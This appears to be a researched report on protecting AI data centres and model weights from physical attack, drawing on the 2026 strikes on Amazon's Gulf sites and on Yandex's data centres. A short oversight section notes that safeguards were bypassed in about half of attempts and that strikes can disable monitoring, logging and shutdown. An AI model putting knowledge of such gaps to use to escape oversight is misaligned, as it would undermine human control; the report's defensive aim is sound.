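# Protecting AI compute and model weights from physical attack and armed conflict

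## What has to be protected, and from what

AI compute consists of specialised chips and the buildings, power supplies and networks that keep them working. Companies and governments use it to train and run AI models. Most of it sits in data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. In wartime, an enemy can bomb them, cut them off or capture them. Protecting them involves engineering, air defence, law and diplomacy.

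An attack can endanger the machines, the trained models stored as files in the same buildings, and much of the equipment people use to monitor what those models do. A measure that protects the files from destruction can make them easier to steal, and a measure that protects the machines may do nothing for the files, so it helps to understand each one before asking how to defend it.

### Inside an AI data centre

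A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, which are computers that store and process data, usually for people somewhere else. According to *Energy demand from AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, storage systems around 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient large site to more than 30% at a less efficient corporate one. Operators rarely use their batteries and backup generators, but need them in case of power cuts to promise reliable service.

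An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one in its accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic AI uses. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), such as those Nvidia designs. Google has its own type, the tensor processing unit. An accelerator needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory, storage and an operating system, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Vendors therefore often sell accelerators as complete racks, the metal cabinets that hold the servers.

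Developers train a large model by wiring many thousands of accelerators together to work on one job. By 2025 the leading clusters had more than 100,000 chips and hardware costing billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used data on over 500 systems.

All this takes a great deal of power in a small space. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts the draw of a conventional data centre at perhaps 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a large AI-focused one can have a capacity of 100 MW or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, put a rack of ordinary processors at 5 to 15 kilowatts and an AI rack at over 100. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one rack the size of a large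 refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, and its cooling system would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can also swing repeatedly by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, so operators add batteries to smooth it. Such a site depends heavily on its utilities. If the cooling stops, the servers have to stop soon after, even if they are undamaged.

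The biggest sites have capacities far above 100 MW. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

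These numbers are the power capacity available to the computing hardware alone, and a site may draw less. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth for a company like Amazon, so New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW at peak. The numbers are outside estimates, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is not certain.

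Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more work per watt. In mid-2024 the leading sites had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026.

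A growing share of the world's AI compute is at a fairly small number of sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 86 sites that together held an estimated 44% of the global total, so the 86 largest sites in the world must hold at least that much.

### Training, weights, checkpoints and inference

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. These learned numbers are the model's weights. (The USCC's glossary treats weights as one kind of "parameter" among several, but most people who write about security call all the learned numbers weights.) Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

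Despite all that goes into them, model weights are not large. RAND, a US research organisation, reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a leading model can reach terabytes in size. A few terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Training a big model can take months, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips some part is always failing. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model as it stands, often with the extra data needed to resume the run. After a breakdown, they load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Engineers first used checkpoints to guard against routine faults, but they work just as well against a bombing if they are stored at another site.

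Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Each cluster of servers that runs inference needs its own copy of the weights nearby, so a developer with customers on several continents has reason to store the weights, its most valuable files, on several continents too. An attack that halts training delays a future model, while an attack that halts inference immediately cuts off any banks, hospitals or ministries using the model.

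### Four kinds of harm

Armed conflict can harm an AI site, or what it holds, in four ways.

- Destruction of hardware. A missile or drone, or the fire that follows, ruins the servers or the plant that powers and cools them. The owner has to buy and install new equipment before the site can work again.
- Denial of power or connections. The machines survive but stand idle. Vogt and Kollars point out that data centres depend on local power, water and data lines, and that an enemy can target those as well. Work resumes when the supply does, which could be a long wait if the grid itself is under attack.
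- Seizure of a site. An army, or a government that has turned hostile, takes control of working machines. Vogt and Kollars raise this about Taiwan, where companies are building AI data centres in the south of the island, away from the ports and the capital on which most invasion scenarios centre. They suggest that capturing that infrastructure intact could become a military task in its own right.
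- Theft of weights. Someone copies the files, and the owner may not notice, since the originals are still there.

Soldiers who seize a site get its chips, and perhaps its weights too if the defenders did not erase or encrypt them in time. RAND's study lists 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories, including "armed break-in" and "military takeover". Most of the others need no soldiers and rely on means such as software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and compromised suppliers. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed about how feasible the ordinary digital attacks were, but their views on physical intrusion varied widely, so the likelihood of theft by force remains a matter of judgement. RAND made its assessment in 2024, before any army had tried to disable a commercial data centre.

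RAND also limited its question to theft, copying and mimicry, leaving out availability, meaning whether the owner can still use the model after something goes wrong. That limit is sensible for a company in peacetime, because theft is the harder problem. In a war zone, the same security team has to prevent theft and keep the model available.

### What can be copied and what cannot

A destroyed chip, unlike a file, cannot be restored from a copy. It has to be replaced with a newly manufactured one, which the buyer has to wait for. The IEA reported in 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, would probably last through at least the end of 2027. Destroying a large cluster therefore costs billions of dollars and causes a delay that more money may not shorten.

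By contrast, a developer can protect weights from destruction cheaply and almost completely by keeping a second copy out of range of an attack on the first. The copy needs only a little storage and some bandwidth, and if the first is destroyed, the developer still has the whole model.

If a model's weights are stolen, the owner cannot recall the copy or check that the thief has deleted it. RAND found that the thief then needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most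 capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

Protecting model weights from loss conflicts with protecting them from theft, because each extra copy makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target. RAND advises centralising all copies on a limited number of closely controlled systems, which would make the weights more vulnerable to missile attack.

If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, theft is no longer a concern and only the hardware needs protection. A country that saved all its weights but lost all its accelerators would be unable to run its models. Some of a developer's value also lies in know-how that is stored in neither the weights nor the chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which an organisation can gather on a few secured servers, with the techniques behind them,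 which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That makes the techniques harder to keep secret, but it should also make them harder to destroy by attacking a building.

### Regions, availability zones and failover

Cloud companies had planned for the loss of a building long before anyone attacked a data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its network into regions, which are geographic clusters of data centres. AWS defines a region as having at least three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and physical security and made up of one or more data centres. Other providers use similar terms, but AWS says some of them often use "region" to mean a single data centre.

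According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, its zones are up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one accident should not reach two of them but close enough for synchronous replication, in which the system records each change in more than one zone before treating it as complete. Signals must travel between zones in a few thousandths of a second, so the second zone cannot be on another continent.

Failover means moving work from a zone that has stopped to another zone. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual Private Cloud* says customers can design applications to do this automatically and without interruption, but the design is up to them. A business that kept everything in one zone to save money has nothing to fail over to, and one that used all three zones in a single region is safe only while the region as a whole survives.

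AWS's list of shared disasters that its zones should withstand covers loss of utility power, disruption of water, severed fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. Zones rely on failures being independent. A fire in one building does not make a fire 50 km away more likely, so three zones rarely fail together. But an enemy can choose to attack all three on the same night, and has drones that fly much further than 100 km.

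Failover also requires spare machines at another site. These are easy to arrange for a website but very hard for a training run that fills a gigawatt campus, because few sites are that large and their owners keep them in use.

### Oversight functions

People oversee AI systems through monitoring, logging, testing, misuse filtering and the power to shut a system down. None of these is reliable alone, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one layer catches what another misses. In tests from that period, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, so losing a layer is serious.

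An AI model's filters, logs and monitoring software also run on servers, often alongside the model, so a strike or a power cut can stop them or erase their records. A shutdown order works only while the people giving it have a connection to the machines and control the building that houses them.

### March 2026

The large cloud companies had strong cyber defences and contingency plans for natural disasters, but until early 2026 a military attack on their buildings was hypothetical. On 1 March, during the war with Iran, drones struck three AWS data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one damaged zone in the United Arab Emirates or only in its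 Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

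## How drone and missile strikes stopped Amazon's Gulf data centres

At the start of 2026, AWS had two regions in the Arab states of the Gulf. It had opened one in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By the end of April, neither could reliably run customers' applications.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that weekend. Iran retaliated against the neighbouring Gulf states, several of which host American bases. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* describes attacks on the bases, airports, hotels, and oil and gas plants.

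Amazon's notices to its customers are the best record of what happened to its buildings, because the company had staff on site and wrote the notices as events unfolded. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a page from a cloud outage tracker, reproduces the UAE notices from the first three days. The notices are terse, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Amazon declined to answer questions about anything beyond them.

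### 1 and 2 March

According to Amazon, objects struck a data centre in one of its three UAE zones at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, and started a fire. Georgia Tech (2026) and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, both put the drones' arrival before dawn, possibly because someone read Amazon's Pacific time as local time.

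In its first notices, Amazon blamed a "localized power issue". It did not mention drones until about 36 hours after it first reported trouble, when it said that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it.

Most accounts date all three hits to 1 March. The UAE notices give a time only for the first, and the second UAE zone failed on the morning of 2 March local time, some 17 hours after the outage began. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* summarises Business Insider's reporting that a second UAE site shut on 1 March after an indirect impact and a small fire. That fits the usual date but conflicts with Amazon's statement that both UAE sites were hit directly. Amazon is the better authority on its own buildings, though neither account explains the discrepancy.

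It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Iran's Fars News Agency said the site was targeted deliberately, according to Fortune (2026), while RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a strike nearby. Amazon's wording is consistent with both accounts, since a drone that missed the data centre could do the same damage as one aimed at something next door.

### How a fire became a regional failure

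Much of the harm came after the impact. Firefighters shut off power to the burning building and its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Backup generators don't help when the fire service needs everything electrical switched off.

Amazon said only that fire suppression had caused further water damage at some sites. Business Insider reported that water rose to more than an inch in one UAE data centre, where over a dozen racks of rented servers, along with others, stopped working and staff had to evacuate.

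Once the building lost power, everything that customers kept only in that zone became unavailable. Amazon steered traffic to the other two zones, and most of its own services had moved within about two and a half hours. Amazon said that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. Failover worked much as intended, but so many customers moved into the remaining zones that new servers took longer to start. Faults in the networking software also prevented some customers from moving their internet addresses from failed servers to working ones until Amazon fixed the problem at about six the next morning, local time.

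Four hours later the second zone began to fail, which took down services that run across the whole region. The most important were S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, because many other AWS products rely on them. Amazon designed S3 to survive the total loss of one zone, and it ran normally after the first fire. With two zones down, a large share of customers' attempts to save or retrieve files failed. Nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, although servers already running in the third zone were supposed to keep running. CloudWatch, which customers use to monitor their systems, also broke down, as did the web console and command-line tools they use to control those systems and needed in order to move out of the region. Amazon confirmed disruption to roughly 60 services, according to The Record.

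A region that can lose one zone may be unable to lose two. Suppose three equal zones share a workload. If each is at most two-thirds full, two of them can take over everything when the third stops. For one zone to carry the whole load, each would have to be at most one-third full, and the operator would be paying for three times the capacity it needs instead of one and a half times. The same limit applies within a zone. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told the Associated Press reporter Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, that if enough of a zone's data centres stop, the rest cannot handle all the work.

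Stored data has a similar limit. A system can survive the loss of any one of three zones if the other two together hold enough data to rebuild every file, but one zone alone may not hold enough. By 3 March, Amazon's engineers had changed the software so that customers could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the buildings.

The attacks immediately disrupted services used by the public. SMEX, a digital rights group, lists the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software provider Snowflake among the affected firms. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also stopped working, although the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS. Some earlier AWS failures, which began in software, had spread around the world, but Chan noted that this one stayed mostly local.

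### Later strikes, from March to July

On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a Jerusalem Post report that Georgia Tech cites. SMEX, relying on civil society reports, says that US and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN article (Goldman, 2026), mentions only one. The bank's data centre may or may not be among those SMEX counts. There is far less evidence about the damage in Tehran than about the damage to Amazon's data centres.

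AWS lost its Bahrain region in stages. On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted the region again (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). On 1 April Iran struck the headquarters of Batelco, the country's main telecoms company, which hosts AWS equipment. Al Bawaba (2026, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*) says Iran used missiles, while Georgia Tech says it used a drone. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the incident involved Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

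The next day the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, and Iranian state media said that Iran had also attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Al Bawaba noted that nobody had yet published an independent assessment of the Dubai damage. Morales reports the Oracle strike as fact in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, but the evidence shows only that Iranian state media claimed it.

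Morales also describes an internal Amazon memo from that period, first reported by the newsletter Big Technology. It listed some zones in both regions as "hard down" (completely unavailable) and others as impaired but functioning. Amazon had no timeline for a return to normal. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

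On 30 April, during what Tom's Hardware (2026) called an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, Amazon issued another notice. It advised customers to move everything still accessible out of the UAE and restore the rest from remote backups. Amazon also stopped billing in its UAE and Bahrain regions and expected repairs to take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. Goldman dates the first attack on the Bahrain data centre to 30 April, probably mistaking the date of this notice for the date of a strike, but Amazon had reported damage in Bahrain eight weeks earlier.

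Fighting resumed, and Iran attacked Bahrain again in July. The IRGC said on 21 July that it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure there and destroyed it. It called the attack retaliation for American strikes the day before on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin in south-western Iran, according to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). ICT Business reports that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a non-profit that monitors conflicts, recorded strikes on a Batelco-run facility at Askar on 18 and 21 July and a strike at Zallaq on 24 July.

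Satellite images support the claim that Iran hit both sites, but not the claim that it destroyed them. The detailed pictures of heavy damage came from the IRGC. Bloomberg News also examined coarser images from the European Space Agency, and an analyst said they showed damage at both sites but not how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon declined to comment. Its Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the July strikes probably interrupted little service, though they may have ended the chance of repairing the region.

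Totals for the whole war differ, partly because sources counted at different times and partly because they disagree about what to include. Georgia Tech counted four strikes on data centres in the UAE and Bahrain by early April, excluding the claimed Oracle strike. Goldman, writing in August, counted at least five data centres attacked by the two sides. Neither mentions Pure DC, a British operator that SMEX says suffered damage at one of its UAE sites.

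### Which customers recovered

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On 1 March it expected to need several hours, on 2 March at least a day, and by 3 March a "prolonged" effort. At the end of April its estimate was months. On 15 September it told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

Data was lost in the first UAE zone that Iran hit and across the Bahrain region. A customer in Bahrain who followed the standard advice and spread copies over several zones could still have lost all of them. Some accounts suggest narrower losses, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, which describes them as data held only at two facilities.

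In September, Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones. One was the zone that had operated normally in early March. By then Amazon listed it as affected too, but didn't say what had happened to it. The company promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers had moved their operations to other regions by then, either by restoring backups or by copying out data they could still reach, according to the notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Customers with backups stored elsewhere could restore them however badly Iran had damaged the Gulf sites, but copying data out required enough of the original region to be working. Bahrain customers could copy data out for weeks, because the first strike damaged only one facility and the region did not go offline until April. Those who acted on Amazon's warnings in early March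 had time to move. If Iran had disabled several Bahrain zones on the first night, many of those customers would have been unable to copy their data.

In the UAE the interval was much shorter. Through 1 March, Amazon was still recommending that customers move to its other UAE zones or to other regions, which was sound advice for an ordinary fire. Customers who moved to the zone that failed the next morning had to move again, by then with control tools that barely worked. On 2 March, Amazon began telling customers to recover in another region, ideally in Europe.

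Some customers may have had no lawful way to prepare, because data residency rules require certain kinds of data to stay inside a country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, describes how a company that keeps everything local could lose it to a missile, while keeping a backup abroad risks heavy fines. Amazon has not said how many customers lost data, or how many of them had kept it in one place because of such rules.

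### Iran's target lists and stated reasons

Iran first gave a military reason for the attack. According to Fars, it hit the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This implies that Iran did not yet know what the facility was used for. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used these data centres at all.

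About ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the IRGC, published a list of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Goldman counts 29 sites on the list, and SMEX around 30. They included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Nvidia and Palantir. SMEX quotes a Euronews report that Iran chose most of the sites for their role in AI development or regional cloud services. The threat followed an attack on a Tehran bank that Iran alleged had killed several employees.

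The other figure in circulation, 18, is the number of American companies Iran named as targets. Iranian state media announced the threat on 31 March, and the list now included Apple, Meta, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell. Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* gives the total of 18 and quotes a warning to employees to leave their workplaces at once. Iran set a deadline of 8 p.m. on 1 April, and the Batelco strike came that day.

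By then Iran was presenting the attacks as retaliation. According to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026), the IRGC called the April strike its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms and said it was a response to assassinations of Iranians. In July it cited Darkhovin as the reason and repeated on Telegram its claim that Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence.

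### What Iran was trying to achieve

The military explanation is a weak account of what Iran could reasonably have expected to achieve in March, although it has some basis. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Fortune reported that the US military was running Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. But a contract with Amazon does not mean that military data was stored in Dubai or Bahrain. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on US military bases unless someone specially authorises an exception, according to researchers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, cited by Georgia Tech. The researchers knew of no such authorisation for the Gulf. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any American military computing.

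RUSI also considers an economic motive plausible, and notes that Iran may have had several motives at once. The Gulf states have been trying to depend less on oil, and have courted American technology companies with cheap land and energy. According to Goldman, six Gulf states have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States. A few cheap drones can make the region look unsafe for that investment. They also use up scarce air defence missiles and hurt companies that drive the American stock market. At least one investor, Pure DC, paused all its investment in the region after its site was damaged, which fits an economic motive.

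The strikes could also serve as coercion, an attempt to change an enemy's behaviour by threatening further harm. Bank customers in Abu Dhabi who could not open their app learned that the war could reach them. From late March, Iran attached conditions and a deadline to its threats, saying it would strike if the assassinations continued. It made another conditional threat in October, when its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

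Georgia Tech also suggests that Iran may have hit the first data centres simply because it could. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. Most did not get through, but those that did also struck many other civilian sites. Data centres are large and fairly fragile, and these had no air defences of their own.

RUSI nevertheless thinks it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, because Iranian strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, the drones could easily hit something as big as a data centre, and Tasnim's list came soon afterwards. The list is the weakest of these arguments, since Iran could have drawn it up to explain an unplanned hit. Luck is a less likely explanation for two direct hits on Amazon buildings in separate zones, though it remains possible with so many weapons in the air. There is little doubt that Iran chose its targets deliberately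 in the Bahrain strikes of April and July, because it threatened American technology companies by name beforehand and claimed the attacks afterwards. The main aim of those strikes seems to have been coercion through economic damage.

### AI hardware and model weights

Amazon has not said whether the racks it lost contained AI chips. Its list of disrupted UAE services included SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models, so the attack interrupted some AI work. This does not show that the attack destroyed AI chips, because SageMaker would have stopped anyway when the power and storage failed.

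Amazon has not said whether the lost files included model weights. If a customer had trained or adapted a model and stored it only in the lost UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, the model was lost with the customer's other data. No published report describes anyone stealing weights or drives from the damaged buildings.

The Stargate UAE campus, the largest AI project in the region, was still under construction when the strikes began. Its backers include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Iran has since explicitly threatened the campus.

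## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centres, including AI supercomputers

In October 2026, after about two weeks of Russian strikes on data centres in and around Kyiv, Ukrainian drones hit Russian buildings that held AI chips. Two of them housed all three supercomputers that Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, uses to train its language models. Amazon has not said whether its damaged buildings in the Gulf held AI chips.

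### Russia's strikes in September

Russia had long bombarded Ukraine's power grid, but it began attacking data centres only on 23 September. Ukrainian officials said an attack that day disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in the Kyiv area (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). By the end of the month Russia had damaged at least six data centres, including those of MiroHost, Parkovy and Data Group, as well as equipment of the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Some sites shut down completely. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight companies, and had attacked some of the sites more than once (Meduza, 2026, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers*).

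Russia's defence ministry said the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the ministry also called the strikes a "forced digital detox", which sounds more like a taunt aimed at ordinary internet users than a description of an attack on military intelligence.

Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford. It therefore had less to lose from strikes on its data centres than it would have had a few years earlier. But households in Kyiv can still lose their internet connection, because the equipment that connects them has to be nearby.

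### Ukraine's strikes from 8 to 18 October

On the night of 7 October, drones set fire to a Yandex data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) calls this the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion. That may be true only of commercial sites, because Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* describes a Ukrainian drone attack on a data centre used by Russian forces.

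Ukraine struck three Yandex sites in four days, leaving little doubt that the data centres were the target. This was unclear after the first strike because the data centre there shares a site with Sasta, a machine-tool maker that Britain sanctioned in 2024 for its links to the defence industry. The next night drones hit Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, and on the night of 10 October they hit another in Vladimir.

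Drones next hit a site at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October, and four days later they hit a St Petersburg data centre serving the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Balakovo site as Sberbank's data centre and AI hub. The Council on Foreign Relations says the site was still under construction, so it is unclear how much computing equipment was inside.

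*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Yandex said the attack had "completely halted" Sasovo and "disabled" part of Kaluga, and that Vladimir was entirely offline. It is unclear from these statements what had happened to the servers.

Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation, though President Volodymyr Zelenskyy did not at first claim them. He said on 9 October that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines whether either country's explanation makes its attacks lawful.

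### Outages and recovery

On 8 October, after only the first of the three strikes, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal. Yandex's search and taxi services stayed online that morning. File storage and online documents failed first, and during the day problems spread to Yandex's email and then to other companies' services, including the classified-ads site Avito, Russian Railways and T-Bank. Meduza suggests that Yandex may have caused some of these later failures itself while shifting work between its remaining servers.

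Yandex said the same day that it had moved Sasovo's work to other sites, which were running normally, although customers might have trouble creating new cloud resources. The company coped fairly well with losing one data centre, as Amazon had on 1 March, but it then lost two more. According to ABC News, Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centres but was unprepared for the loss of three.

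As with Amazon's zones, surviving a bigger loss takes far more spare capacity. If the six sites were the same size, they could cover the loss of one if each was at most five-sixths full, but covering the loss of three would require each to be at most half full. This is only a rough guide, because Yandex's sites differ in size and part of Kaluga kept working. Yandex says it had invested in spare capacity and equipment before the attacks, according to Eastmoney's *Russia's Yandex Withdraws 2026 Guidance After Data Centre Attacks* (2026, in Chinese). That may help explain why it recovered as quickly as it did.

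The outages reportedly led arbitration courts to cancel or postpone hearings, and DIESL lists digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors among the services affected. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that payments, navigation and cloud services were still failing more than a week after the last strike on Yandex. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* describes disruption to daily life in other countries where Yandex operates. DIESL's data suggest that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex for email or for the address system that directs internet traffic to their websites.

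DIESL also found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex, which gives some reason to doubt that the strikes paralysed the Russian state. This figure probably understates the exposure, because an agency can also depend on Yandex indirectly, through a supplier that rents servers from Yandex.

Yandex had restored most services by 11 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which says the sites hit in October accounted for roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. Repairing the buildings and equipment will take longer, with the usual estimate being up to six months. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) traces that estimate to a single industry source quoted in the newspaper Kommersant.

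On 10 November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of customers' cloud data but could not recover the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the company's report for 2025. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex did not say how much data the percentages represent or how it calculated them. Meduza takes 2.84% as a share of everything in Yandex's cloud, while The Moscow Times takes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected, which would be a smaller loss.

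How well data was protected depended heavily on the type of storage. Yandex automatically keeps copies of files uploaded to its cloud storage in several data centres. It left customers who rented virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on its servers, to arrange their own backups, and some evidently had not done so.

### What happened to the supercomputers

Sasovo housed two of the three Yandex supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed the third, Galushkin. Chervonenkis is the most powerful supercomputer publicly disclosed in Russia. It ranked 19th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 2021 but has since fallen into the second hundred. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, all three use Nvidia A100 accelerators, which launched in 2020.

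In mid-October, four computing specialists told T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, that they were convinced the attacks had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) republished their reasoning in full. Yandex cools its data centres by blowing filtered outside air through the racks, so during a fire the fans could have drawn in soot even if the flames never reached the computers. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board, and smoke can corrode the connections. The specialists thought cleaning could take months. Much depended on the state of the filters and on how far Yandex had got with installing liquid cooling, which they considered safer in a fire.

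Yandex contradicted them on 26 October, in its first public comment on the machines. It said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to new sites, where it was setting them up to resume training language models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) makes clear that the machines were not yet back online.

Yandex knows the condition of its computers, while the specialists were working from the design of the buildings. But Yandex has good commercial reasons to play down the damage, and nobody independent has confirmed its account. The move is some evidence for that account, since a company is unlikely to transport and reinstall racks it believes are ruined, but moving them would still make sense if some of the boards had burnt out. The best test will be whether the three supercomputers return to their old performance.

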